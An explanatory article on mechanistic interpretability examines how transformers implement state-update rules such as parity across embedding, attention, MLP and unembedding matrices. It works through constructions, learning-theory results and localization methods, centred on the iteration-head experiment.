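# How transformers implement next-state functions across several weight matrices

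## States, next-state functions and the matrices of a transformer

A transformer is the neural network behind almost all current language models. It takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or symbols) and gives a score to every token that could come next. Everything it has learned is stored in its weights, large matrices of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what computation those matrices perform and which matrices perform each part.

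Many tasks involve a rule for updating a state. Someone who follows a chess game from a list of moves, or runs a program line by line on paper, keeps track of the current state and uses each move or instruction to work out the next state. The rule stays the same from step to step. If a transformer has learned to apply such a rule, and has not found some way around it, its weights must encode the rule. Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, looked for the rule in a very small transformer. In a simple case, a single block of the network seemed to hold the whole rule, but in "more general contexts" they found that several matrices implemented it jointly.

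### The next-state function

Cabannes and colleagues define an iterative algorithm by a sequence of inputs $x_1, \dots, x_L$, a starting state and an update rule:

$$s_0 = \text{Init}, \qquad s_t = F(s_{t-1}, x_t).$$

$F$ is the next-state function, also called the successor function or, in automata theory, the transition function. State tracking is the task of working out the current state from the inputs so far.

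Two properties of $F$ matter when looking for it inside a network. $F$ does not depend on $t$, so the same rule applies at every step. $F$ also depends on the past only through $s_{t-1}$, so it takes two arguments no matter how long the history is.

The standard small example is the parity problem, which asks whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. (Permutation parity, which concerns the number of swaps in a reordering, is a different problem.) The state starts at 0, and $F(s,x)$ is 0 if $s$ and $x$ are equal and 1 if they differ. On the string 1, 0, 1, 1 the algorithm runs like this:

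| Step | Old state | Input | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The final state is 1, which is correct because the string has three 1s. These four steps use only three of the four possible cases. The full function is $F(0,0)=0$, $F(0,1)=1$, $F(1,0)=1$ and $F(1,1)=0$, which is the transition table of a finite automaton. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, write such a machine as $(\Sigma, Q, q_0, \delta)$, where $\Sigma$ is the alphabet of inputs, $Q$ is the set of states, $q_0$ is the initial state and $\delta$ is the transition function. For parity, $\Sigma$ and $Q$ are both $\{0,1\}$, $q_0$ is 0, and $\delta$ is $F$.

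Cabannes and colleagues also trained their models on the copying rule, $F(s,x)=x$, and on $F(s,x)=sx+1$ in arithmetic modulo 11, whose table has 121 entries. A large table can make a rule hard to implement, but so can the need to combine the old state with the input. Copying needs only the input, whereas in parity neither the old state nor the input gives any information about the new state on its own.

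### One token through one layer

Cabannes and colleagues gave their models each problem as a single sequence of tokens: a marker for the task, the inputs, an end-of-input marker, and then the states in order. Suppose the input string is 1, 0, 1, 1 and the model has already generated the first three states, 1, 1, 0. The next token should be $s_4 = F(0,1) = 1$. The old state, 0, is the last token in the sequence, but the input, $x_4 = 1$, is several positions back.

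*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the equations for what happens next. With row vectors and no bias terms, they are:

The embedding matrix $W_E$ turns the token at position $i$ into a vector $h_i$, to which the model in this example also adds a vector for the position. This is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every later block adds its output. An attention head then compares position $i$ with every position $j$ up to and including $i$, using its query and key matrices:

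$$a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{h_i W_Q W_K^{\top} h_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right).$$

Here $d_h$ is the width of the head, and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Those weights are the attention pattern. They settle where the head reads from, and the value and output matrices settle what it copies and how it writes the copy down:

$$h_i' = h_i + \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, h_j W_V W_O.$$

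The "$h_i\,+$" at the front is the residual addition. A layer usually has several heads, and their outputs simply add up. Next comes the feed-forward block, or MLP, which works on each position separately and applies a nonlinear function $g$ to each number in its middle layer:

$$h_i'' = h_i' + g(h_i' W_{\text{in}})\,W_{\text{out}}.$$

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the residual stream into one score, or logit, per token: $\text{logits} = h_i'' W_U$. Real models also normalise the vector before each block. Ferrando and colleagues note that this step is linear, apart from a constant shift, if one treats the vector's standard deviation as a constant.

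Most of this computation is linear. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a thought experiment in which one runs the model once to record its attention patterns, then runs it again with those patterns frozen. In a transformer made only of attention layers, the logits are then a linear function of the tokens. In an ordinary transformer, the embedding, the value-output path, the residual addition, $W_{\text{in}}$, $W_{\text{out}}$ and the unembedding are also linear, so with the attention patterns frozen, and normalisation aside, the only remaining nonlinearity is $g$.

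This has a consequence for parity. Let $D(s,x)$ be the logit for the token 1 minus the logit for the token 0. If nothing nonlinear happens after the head has brought $x$ to the position of $s$, then the two contribute separately, and $D(s,x) = a(s) + b(x)$ for some functions $a$ and $b$. It follows that

$$D(0,0) + D(1,1) = D(0,1) + D(1,0).$$

But parity requires both terms on the left to be negative and both on the right to be positive, so no choice of $a$ and $b$ works. If the attention pattern does not depend on the input values, an MLP must therefore act after $s$ and $x$ have been combined. Cabannes and colleagues report that, for a given length, the patterns in their trained models varied only negligibly with the input values, so the condition holds there. Copying does not need this MLP, because $D(s,x)=b(x)$ is enough and a head can write the answer directly into the residual stream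 for the unembedding to read.

Does this put $F$ in the MLP? Only in part. Suppose the head attends entirely to $x_t$, and ignore the position vectors. Write $e(s)$ and $e(x)$ for the embeddings of the old state and the input, and $w_u$ for the column of $W_{\text{in}}$ that feeds neuron $u$. The neuron's activation is then

$$n_u = g\big(e(s)\,w_u + e(x)\,W_V W_O\, w_u\big),$$

and it affects the logits through its row of $W_{\text{out}}$ multiplied by $W_U$. The bend happens in the MLP. But which entry of the table comes out depends on products of matrices, and a change to one factor in a product can cancel a change to its neighbour. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and leave the model's behaviour exactly as it was. The matrices in these products are the MLP, the value and output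 matrices, the unembedding and the embedding. Except for the embedding, that is the list Cabannes and colleagues gave for their general case. The algebra makes a joint implementation unsurprising, though it leaves open how much of the work each matrix does in any particular trained model.

### Where the state lives

A transformer applies each of its layers once per token. A layer cannot read its own earlier output, so the transformer has no equivalent of the variable $s$ that the algorithm keeps overwriting. Cabannes and colleagues describe two ways to compute the state in a single pass. The model can use a new layer for each update, so a longer input needs a deeper model. Or it can compute the state directly from all the inputs, which for parity means adding up the 1s and checking whether the total is odd.

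Transformers can, in principle, compute the state from scratch for many update rules. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proves that, given a standard conjecture in complexity theory, an idealised transformer of fixed depth can solve exactly the "soluble" state-tracking problems. This idealised transformer splits its attention evenly among the best-scoring positions, and its numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length. Roughly, the soluble problems are those that break down into overwriting a value and counting modulo a prime. They include parity but not tracking arbitrary reorderings of five objects. However, transformers do not necessarily learn everything they can express. In the paper's experiments, transformers with 275 million parameters, trained on sequences of 8 to 256 updates, failed to generalise perfectly to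 longer sequences even on the easiest class of problem. On the hardest class, they did not fully learn even the lengths they had trained on.

Chain of thought, in which a model writes intermediate tokens before its answer, removes the difficulty by putting the state outside the network. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, describe generation as one function $\mathcal{M}$ that the computer applies again and again to a growing sequence,

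$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal{M}(S_k),$$

where $\oplus$ appends the new token. The sequence is all that passes from one round to the next. Practical systems do keep a cache of keys and values between rounds, but it holds only what the model could recompute from the tokens. Levy and colleagues compare the arrangement to a person at a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word to the board each time.

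If the words on the board are the states $s_1, s_2, \dots$, then each round needs only one application of $F$. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier theoretical work had shown that a transformer can represent any finite automaton with a number of intermediate steps proportional to the length of the input. In each round, the model must fetch $x_t$ and combine it with $s_{t-1}$. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) assigns the fetching to attention and the combining to the MLP. In its theory, the MLP already holds the one-step rule and its weights stay frozen, while attention learns to find the right input. This division is a convenient modelling assumption rather than a finding about where trained models store the rule.

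A correct list of states doesn't prove that the model reads them. Cabannes and colleagues found that a transformer with a single layer, too shallow for the two-layer mechanism they call an iteration head, could still learn to write correct parity states. A model could do this by recounting the inputs up to position $t$ at each step, in which case its weights would not implement a next-state function $F(s_{t-1}, x_t)$.

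### Used, needed and sufficient

Suppose a model does apply $F$ to the states it has written. The question of where $F$ is can still mean several things. We may want to know which weights the model uses to compute the new state, which weights are necessary (the skill fails without them), or which weights are sufficient (retraining only these gives the model the rule).

A model can depend on weights that encode nothing about the rule. In the parity example, the model could not find $x_t$ without its query and key matrices, and its answers would be useless, but the same attention pattern would work equally well for copying. Some of the weights a model uses are also not strictly necessary. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) discusses backup heads, which take over much of the work when an experimenter disables the head that normally does it.

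Sufficiency is the trickiest of the three because it depends on what the retraining is for. Suppose someone wants a model that has learned parity to follow the reverse rule, which gives 1 wherever parity gives 0. Retraining the MLP could do this, and so could exchanging the two columns of the unembedding matrix that score the tokens 0 and 1. A new value-output path could also do it by writing the code for 0 when the head attends to a 1 and the code for 1 when it attends to a 0, since flipping the input flips the result. The three edits produce identical behaviour at every step. Success with any one of them shows that those weights can produce the new rule, given the rest of the model, but is much weaker evidence about where the old rule was.

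In trained models, too, tests of necessity and sufficiency give different answers about where a skill is located. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity*, trained a transformer both to search graphs and to memorise random sequences. Removing any single type of module destroyed both abilities, yet every type of module could learn either kind of task to some extent.

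Researchers have five main ways of intervening on a model to locate a function, and each bears on a different question.

- *Targeted fine-tuning*: the experimenter trains a chosen group of weights further and freezes all the others. This answers whether that group is sufficient to learn the task, with the rest of the model as it stands.
- *Reset-and-recovery*: the experimenter gives one group of weights fresh random values, retrains the whole model and times how fast the skill comes back. This answers how central the group was to the skill, since a slow return suggests that the model had to rebuild much of it.
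- *Ablation*: the experimenter overwrites a component's output with zeros, or with its average over a dataset, and does no training. This answers whether the model needs that component.
- *Activation patching*: the experimenter runs the model on two inputs and overwrites an activation in one run with the activation from the same place in the other. This answers which places carry the difference between the two inputs.
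- *Causal tracing*: the experimenter adds noise to part of the input so that the answer degrades, then restores the clean activations one place at a time. This answers where a restoration is enough to bring the answer back.

Patching can be done in two directions, which Heimersheim and Nanda warn are not symmetric. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests what is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests what is necessary to maintain it. Suppose that a component C works only if A and B both do. Restoring A alone then has no effect, because B is still corrupt, but corrupting either one breaks the output. If C needs only one of them, restoring either one restores the output, and corrupting only one has no effect. "Sufficient" here describes an activation in a network with fixed weights, not a group of weights that would suffice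 after retraining.

The choice of corrupted input also matters. In a parity task, for example, flipping both the old state and the current input leaves the new state the same, so the original and corrupted prompts would have the same answer and there would be no change to trace.

Locating $F$ is also difficult because a late activation from a clean run already contains the results of the clean computation before it. Restoring the last MLP's output may therefore bring back the right state regardless of how much of the computation earlier matrices did. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which introduced causal tracing in this form, accordingly describes strong effects just before the prediction as unsurprising. The new finding, across 1,000 factual statements given to GPT-2 XL, was a second site of strong effects in the middle layers, at the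 last token of the subject's name. Restoring an MLP's output there raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for attention.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found almost no connection between the tracing results that point to these MLPs and where editing a fact works. After accounting for which layer was edited, the tracing results explained at most a further 3.2% of the variance in whether the edit worked. Detecting a skill in a model's activations also doesn't show that the model needs those activations. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) averaged out the coordinates of the residual stream that a simple linear probe relied on most to detect a skill, and accuracy on that skill did not change in any of 32 cases. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026)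 identifies attention heads that are necessary for a particular task but not sufficient for it.

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends looking for agreement between interventions: patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, a simpler replacement should preserve it, and the effect should carry over to new examples. Methods that involve training have an added problem, because training can move the mechanism they are meant to find. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) tracked the components behind various tasks during fine-tuning. The attention circuits behind skills tended to migrate to other components, while the MLP circuits behind stored knowledge mostly stayed where they were.

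## What constructions and proofs say about where the function can sit

Before looking inside a trained network, theorists can ask which weights could hold a next-state function. Some write down weights by hand and prove that they compute the function. Others prove what gradient descent will find in a simplified model.

### A transition table in the feed-forward block

*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) proves that a transformer whose weights take up a fixed number of bits can simulate any Turing machine, provided that its context window is long enough. The transformer simulates a Post machine, a finite automaton with a queue. At each step the machine removes the symbol at the front of the queue, looks up that symbol and its current state in a table $\delta$ to get a new state and a new symbol, and adds the new symbol to the back. The context window serves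 as the queue. Each token is a pair of a symbol and a state, so the newest token carries the current state and the oldest token in the window carries the symbol at the front.

A small example is a parity machine with two states and three symbols (0, 1 and a filler, #). At each step, the machine updates its state by the parity rule and adds a # to the queue. Halting doesn't matter here. The input is again 1, 0, 1, 1, and the window holds five tokens.

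Consider the third step, where the state should go from 1 to 0. The newest token is (#, 1) and the oldest is (1, 0), an input token whose symbol is 1. In Li and Wang's construction the residual stream for this machine has nine coordinates: a constant 1, three for the token's own symbol, one for its state, three empty slots and a position flag. The flag is 1 for the newest token, 2 for the oldest and 0 for the rest. The two vectors are

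$$\text{newest: } (1 \mid 0,0,1 \mid 1 \mid 0,0,0 \mid 1), \qquad \text{oldest: } (1 \mid 0,1,0 \mid 0 \mid 0,0,0 \mid 2).$$

The attention score is simply the flag, and the head puts all its weight on the highest score, so it reads the oldest token. Its value matrix copies the symbol code $(0,1,0)$ into the empty slots and adds the flag to the flag already there. The newest position now holds

$$(1 \mid 0,0,1 \mid 1 \mid 0,1,0 \mid 3).$$

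The feed-forward block takes the state 1 and the copied symbol 1 and returns the one-hot vector for the token $\delta(1,1) = (\#,0)$. The unembedding is the identity matrix, so the model outputs that token. Everything specific to parity is in the feed-forward block, so replacing $\delta$ with another table of the same size would change only that block.

The identity unembedding is partly a convenience. With $c$ bits for the state, the stream has $c+8$ coordinates but there are $3 \cdot 2^c$ possible tokens, so a vector with one entry per token does not fit once $c \geq 2$. One could widen the stream, or have the feed-forward block write the new symbol and state in the compact code and let the unembedding match that code to a token. The second option would split the last part of the computation between the feed-forward block and the unembedding.

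Li and Wang specify the feed-forward block by its inputs and outputs, while Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, specifies the individual neurons. The paper's main theorem relates the size of a network's weights to the length of the shortest program for the same function, and one step of the proof constructs a looped transformer that simulates a Turing machine. A looped transformer applies the same layer repeatedly to its own output, so the state can stay in the residual stream without being written out as a token. Each position in the context stores one symbol of the machine's tape, and the cell the machine is reading (the active cell) also stores the state. One attention head copies the symbol and state from the left neighbour, a second copies them from the right neighbour, and a third copies them from the active cell to every position.

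For each state $q$ and symbol $a$, the MLP has a neuron

$$A_{q,a} = \operatorname{relu}(s_q + v_a - 1),$$

where relu replaces negative numbers with 0, $s_q$ is 1 if the cell is active in state $q$, and $v_a$ is 1 if the cell holds the symbol $a$. The neuron outputs 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. In other words, it is an AND gate. Three more neurons for each pair run the same test on the information that the three heads have copied.

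In the same transition, the machine is in state 1, reads a 1, erases it, moves right and enters state 0. At the active cell, the neuron for state 1 and symbol 1 has the value $A_{1,1} = \operatorname{relu}(1+1-1) = 1$, and its output weights replace the symbol 1 with a blank. At the cell to the right, the left-looking head has delivered the same state and symbol, so the matching neuron there is also 1, and its output weights make that cell active in state 0. Other neurons erase the old state, which the residual addition would otherwise carry along. The neuron for state 1 and symbol 0 has the value $\operatorname{relu}(1+0-1) = 0$ and contributes nothing. Every weight in the simulator is $-1$, 0 or 1.

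In this network, one can identify the weights that implement a single entry of the table. The input weights detect a pair of a state and a symbol, and the output weights produce the consequence. Networks for two Turing machines with the same states and symbols differ only in their output weights.

Neither construction includes normalisation. Li and Wang omit it for simplicity and say their result can be extended to cover it. Both constructions also use attention that picks out the highest score exactly, whereas real models use a softmax. Li and Wang's position flags depend on the length of the window, so a longer input needs a new positional encoding, but all other parameters stay the same.

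*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single transformer with finite precision and everything fixed, including a standard rotary positional encoding, cannot reproduce some Turing machines on inputs of every length, so such transformers are not universal. One of these machines does ordinary arithmetic with fractions. The proof relies on rounding, which makes the position codes start to repeat and turns very small attention weights into zero. Both effects prevent the transformer from finding the right input. The transition table is the same size however long the input is, so this limit has little bearing on whether a feed-forward block can hold the table.

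### Tables outside the feed-forward block

A transformer can simulate a Turing machine whose rule is stored in token embeddings rather than in an MLP. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) built such a transformer in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, using ALTA, a compiler that translates symbolic programs into transformer weights. Their model reads its program from "prompt tokens" placed before the input. The learnable embeddings of those tokens encode the program, while the attention and MLP weights act as a fixed interpreter. The MLPs would still help to implement the interpreter's transition table, but someone who wanted the model to compute a different function would change the embeddings and leave the MLPs alone.

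Musat's main proof uses a similar arrangement, in which the program is a pattern of non-zero entries in the MLP's input matrix. The network copies the program into its context symbol by symbol, and a fixed interpreter then runs it. Training may not find anything like this. Shaw and colleagues built a solution to an algorithmic task by hand and found that standard optimisers starting from random weights failed to reach one as simple.

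Attention can hold some tables too. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, studied a lookup with two arguments. A subject $s$ (say, France) and a relation $r$ (say, capital) appear among noise tokens, and the model must give the answer $a^*(s,r)$. This has the same form as a next-state function, with the subject as the old state and the relation as the input. Nichani and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can answer every question correctly by storing the table either in its value matrices, with no MLP, or in the MLP. Under some conditions on the model's dimensions, the block that stores the table needs a number of parameters proportional to the number of facts, up to logarithmic factors.

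The theorem assumes, however, that no two relations share an answer. For example, no capital is also a president. This helps a model that can only add, because the token "France" can raise the scores of all answers about France and the token "capital" can raise the scores of all capitals, so only Paris gets both increases. Copying meets the assumption if we treat the current input as the relation, because the input 0 always gives 0 and the input 1 always gives 1. Parity violates the assumption because either input can lead to either state, and the additive argument in the previous section rules out the version without an MLP for parity.

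If the table is in an MLP, one should be able to take that MLP out and put in another. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, derived a formula for an MLP that stores any table from single keys to values. In its simplest form the MLP computes

$$\mathbf{B}\,(\mathbf{A}\mathbf{x} \odot \mathbf{G}\mathbf{x}),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{G}$ are random, and only $\mathbf{B}$ depends on the table. The number of facts it can store grows with the number of parameters at the best possible rate. But storing the facts correctly was not enough for a transformer to use them. Attention delivers a slightly noisy version of each key, so the right answer has to win by a clear margin. Once it did, swapping in an MLP with a new set of facts changed the model's answers almost perfectly, with few side effects. When 10% of the facts changed,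 the scores of earlier editing methods fell as low as about 30%.

*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) trained a transformer around one fact-storing MLP, replaced that MLP with one holding different facts, and measured how often the answers followed the new facts. A transformer that had memorised the facts in its attention weights would fail this test. Four changes together were enough to make the transformer rely on the MLP: giving the transformer and the MLP the same embeddings, removing the residual connections, freezing the normalisation before the MLP, and freezing the value and output matrices at the identity. These changes remove most of the other places where the network could recode the facts or bypass the MLP, all of which are available in an ordinary transformer.

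### What gradient descent learns when the rest is fixed

In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025), the model learns the update rule by gradient descent, whereas most earlier proofs about how transformers learn chain of thought built the rule into the model. Each problem contains statements such as $x_1 = g_1(x_0)$ and $x_2 = g_2(x_1)$, followed by the values found so far, beginning with $x_0 = y_0$. The model has to write the next value, $y_{\ell+1} = g_{\ell+1}(y_\ell)$, so the next-state function is $F(y,g) = g(y)$. Each $g$ comes from a group, a collection of reversible operations that is closed under composition.

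The model has one layer and no positional encoding. It has only two sets of trainable parameters, and Huang and colleagues train them one after the other:

- In the first stage, gradient descent updates the feed-forward weights $W$ on problems with one step. The attention matrix $Q$, which merges the query and key matrices, stays at zero, so the head averages evenly over the statements.
- In the second stage, $W$ stays frozen and gradient descent updates $Q$ on problems with two steps. Even then, only two of the 25 blocks of $Q$ can change. One learns to find the statement with the next operation, and the other learns to find the current value.

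The embeddings and biases never change. The model has no separate value, output or unembedding matrices. Attention returns a weighted average of the embedded statements, and the feed-forward block turns that average directly into logits.

The simplest groups in the paper work like the rotations of a dial, where exactly one operation takes any given state to any other. For these, Huang and colleagues proved that the first stage ends with one active neuron for each pair of operation and state. The neuron has weights of about $B$ on its own operation and state and about $-B$ on the others, for a large number $B$. Since attention averages the two statements, the neuron receives about $B$ if both the operation and the state match and about 0 if only one does. This is close to Musat's AND gate, except that gradient descent found the weights.

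This model, Musat's simulator and Garcia and colleagues' simplest construction all hold the rule's table in the MLP, but in different halves of it. In this model, each neuron belongs to a particular output state from the start and adds to that state's logit with a fixed weight, so the rule can only be in the neurons' input weights. In the other two, the input weights are the same for every rule, and the output weights contain the rule.

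When the group contains every permutation of $n$ states, many operations have the same effect on a given state. A single neuron in the learned block handles all $(n-1)!$ operations that send a state $y$ to a state $j$, so $n^2$ active neurons cover $n \cdot n!$ entries of the table. A neuron in a trained model may therefore correspond to a family of entries.

Permutations make precise attention harder to learn. With five states, 24 of the 120 permutations send a given state to a given target, so a head that attends to the wrong statement still gets the right answer about a fifth of the time, which weakens the training signal. For the dial-like groups, Huang and colleagues proved that training on one and two steps is enough to solve much longer problems, up to a length that grows as a power of the vocabulary size. For permutations, they could guarantee success only up to a constant multiple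 of the training length, unless the model then trained on its own answers to progressively longer problems. The feed-forward block stays the same as problems get longer, but attention weakens because there are more irrelevant statements.

The proof implies less about location than it may seem to. In the first stage, only the feed-forward weights could change, so the rule had to end up there if the model learned it at all. The proof shows that gradient descent succeeds and that the solution has a definite form. It doesn't show whether a model with trainable value, output and unembedding matrices would put the rule in the same place.

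*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* starts from a frozen MLP of this kind, which receives $\tfrac12(g+y)$, the average of an operation's and a state's embeddings, and returns $g(y)$. The paper assumes that each operation-state pair has a neuron with weight $B$ on $g$, very slightly more than $B$ on $y$, and $-B$ on every other symbol, and it cites an earlier proof that supervised training can produce such weights. Reinforcement learning then trains only $Q$, with a reward of 1 if the final state is correct and 0 otherwise.

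Models can learn short chains this way. For chains beyond a certain constant length, the gradient at the start of training is exponentially small in the length, because a head that spreads its attention evenly almost never applies the right operations in the right order. A model can therefore have learned every entry of the transition table and still fail almost completely at state tracking. Supervision at every step avoids the small gradient.

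### Three ways to reverse the parity rule

The previous section noted that one could reverse the parity rule by editing the MLP, the unembedding or the value-output path. A network small enough to write out in full shows how these edits work and what limits the choice between them.

Parity's next-state function is the logical operation XOR, and two neurons are enough to compute it:

$$y = \operatorname{relu}(s+x) - 2\operatorname{relu}(s+x-1).$$

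Suppose that the embedding gives the token 0 the code $(1,0)$ and the token 1 the code $(0,1)$, and that the head copies the input's code into two coordinates of its own. After attention, the residual stream at the position of the old state is

$$(1-s,\; s,\; 1-x,\; x,\; 0),$$

with the last coordinate free for the MLP's result, $y$. The second neuron needs no bias term, because $s+x-1$ is the second coordinate minus the third. The unembedding gives the token 1 the logit $y$ and the token 0 the logit $1-y$, taking the constant 1 from the sum of the first two coordinates.

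| $s$ | $x$ | $\operatorname{relu}(s+x)$ | $\operatorname{relu}(s+x-1)$ | $y$ (XOR) | Reversed rule (XNOR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Any one of these edits produces the reversed rule, XNOR:

- *In the unembedding*, exchange the two columns that score the tokens. The token 1 now gets the logit $1-y$.
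- *In the value-output path*, exchange the two coordinates that the head writes, so that the stream contains $(x, 1-x)$ instead of $(1-x, x)$. The unchanged MLP then computes the XOR of $s$ and $1-x$, which is the XNOR of $s$ and $x$. With these codes the exchange is a linear map. If a single number represented the input, turning $x$ into $1-x$ would also require a constant.
- *In the MLP*, change the input weights so that the result is $\operatorname{relu}(s+1-x) - 2\operatorname{relu}(s-x)$.

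Swapping the codes for 0 and 1 in the embedding does not work, because the old state and the input use the same tokens. The swap flips both, which leaves the new state unchanged.

The three edited models behave identically on parity but might behave differently on other tasks. If the same model also copies its input using the same head and unembedding, the first two edits would disrupt copying, but an edit to neurons used only for parity would not.

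The value-output path adds a further ambiguity. Let $P$ be the matrix that exchanges the two coordinates. Since $(W_V P)\,W_O = W_V\,(P\,W_O)$, one can make the second edit in the value matrix or in the output matrix and get exactly the same head. More generally, for any invertible matrix $A$ of the right size,

$$W_V W_O = (W_V A)(A^{-1} W_O).$$

No other operation comes between the two matrices, so the equality holds for every input and every task. A trained model has a particular $W_V$ and $W_O$, but asking which of them holds part of a rule makes sense only after fixing a convention for $A$. The product of the two matrices does not depend on that convention.

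The other matrices are less interchangeable. Rotating the residual stream requires changing every matrix that reads from or writes to it. Inside the MLP, the nonlinearity separates $W_{\text{in}}$ from $W_{\text{out}}$, so one can reorder the neurons, or double a neuron's input weights and halve its output weights, but one generally can't move an arbitrary linear map from one matrix to the other.

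### From copying to parity

All three edits start from a network that already combines $s$ and $x$. Suppose instead that the MLP only copies, with one neuron, $\operatorname{relu}(x)$, that reads the fourth coordinate and writes $x$ as the result. If this MLP, the embedding and the attention pattern stay fixed, no change to the value, output and unembedding matrices can make the network compute XOR. Only the head can write to the fourth coordinate, so the neuron's output depends on $x$ alone. Everything else reaches the logits by addition, so the difference between the two logits has the form $a(s) + b(x)$, and no function of that form gives XOR.

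Reversing parity thus requires only a relabelling, which several matrices can supply, whereas turning copying into parity requires an interaction between the state and the input. Cabannes and colleagues turned copying into parity by fine-tuning one MLP.

The impossibility depends on the copying MLP being as clean as this one, though. The neuron $\operatorname{relu}(x)$ behaves like a linear function only because its input is never negative during copying. Suppose that the embedding may change as well, and give the code for the token 0 an extra $-1$ in the fourth coordinate. With a suitable value-output path, the same neuron now receives $s+x-1$ and acts as an AND gate. One such neuron is enough, since XOR also equals

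$$s + x - 2\operatorname{relu}(s+x-1),$$

and the residual stream can carry $s+x$ to the unembedding without any help from the MLP. This network computes parity with an MLP that has not changed since it was copying.

A trained MLP is likely to be even easier to reuse for another function. It has many neurons, and training on copying puts little pressure on each one to ignore the old state completely. Some neurons may already respond to particular combinations of $s$ and $x$, even though copying doesn't use those responses. A new unembedding could use them, or a new value-output path could push other neurons past their activation thresholds. If a trained copying model could learn parity with its MLP frozen, that would mean the MLP had usable nonlinearity left over, which is consistent with the argument above.

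Normalisation can also make $s$ and $x$ interact, without an MLP. Suppose that the stream contains a constant 1 in one direction and that the head adds the code for $x$ to the same two coordinates as the code for $s$. If $s$ and $x$ differ, the squared length of the vector is $1+1+1=3$. If they are equal, the sum is twice one code, so the squared length is $1+4=5$. One common kind of normalisation divides the vector by its length, up to a constant factor. This division turns the constant 1 into $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$ in the first case and $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$ in the second. Subtracting 0.5 then gives a number that is positive when $s$ and $x$ differ and negative when they are equal, so its sign computes XOR.

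The subtraction is essential here because, without a bias, a final normalisation multiplies all the logits by the same positive number and can't change which token has the highest logit. Some models have a bias at that point, and most normalise before every block, so the absence of a suitable MLP in such a model would not by itself show that the network can't combine the state and the input.

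## The iteration-head experiment: fine-tuning one MLP to change the rule

The claim that several matrices jointly implement the next-state function comes from a paper that Cabannes and colleagues, most of them at Meta's research laboratory FAIR, posted in June 2024 and revised that October. The paper mainly studies how a transformer that writes out its intermediate states finds the input it needs for the next one. They propose that it uses an iteration head, a circuit across two layers in which every step except the last is the same for every rule. This helps researchers locate the rule, because they can change it and see which weights have to change with it.

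### Finding the right input

Cabannes and colleagues leave the task marker out of their numbering. The inputs occupy positions 1 to $L$. The end-of-input marker is at position $L+1$ and also stands for the initial state $s_0$. In general, the state $s_{t-1}$ is at position $L+t$. To write $s_t$, the model needs $x_t$, which is $L$ positions before the latest token, $s_{t-1}$.

If $L$ never changed, a head could learn to look back a fixed distance. *Learning Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought State Tracking in a Solvable Transformer Model* (Forner, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified transformer of this kind. It has a single block, the operation it needs is always the same number of positions back, and a special MLP module applies that operation to the current state. The architecture fixes these roles in advance, so the model is not evidence about where an ordinary transformer would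 implement the rule.

When $L$ varies, one attention head in one layer is not enough. Suppose the latest token is at position 8. In a string of four inputs the model needs $x_4$ next, but in a string of five it needs $x_3$. The ratio between two positions' softmax weights depends only on their scores, and in the first layer each score depends only on the tokens and positions being compared. If positions 3, 4 and 8 hold the same tokens in both strings, the head must divide its attention between positions 3 and 4 in the same ratio, so it can't put more weight on position 4 in one string and on position 3 in the other.

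The iteration head solves this problem by first finding out where the input ended:

1. The head in the first layer attends to the end-of-input marker and copies the code for its position, $L+1$. The residual stream already contains the code for the current position, $L+t$.
2. The first MLP subtracts one position from the other: $(L+t)-(L+1)+1 = t$.
3. The head in the second layer uses the result to attend to position $t$ and copies $x_t$.
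4. The second MLP computes $s_t = F(s_{t-1}, x_t)$. No head has to fetch $s_{t-1}$, because it is the latest token and the residual stream carries it.

On the string 1, 0, 1, 1, with the end-of-input marker at position 5, the ideal circuit computes parity like this:

| Latest token | Its position | Subtraction | Token fetched | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of input | 5 | 5 − 5 + 1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
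| 1 | 6 | 6 − 5 + 1 = 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 − 5 + 1 = 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 8 | 8 − 5 + 1 = 4 | 1 | 1 |
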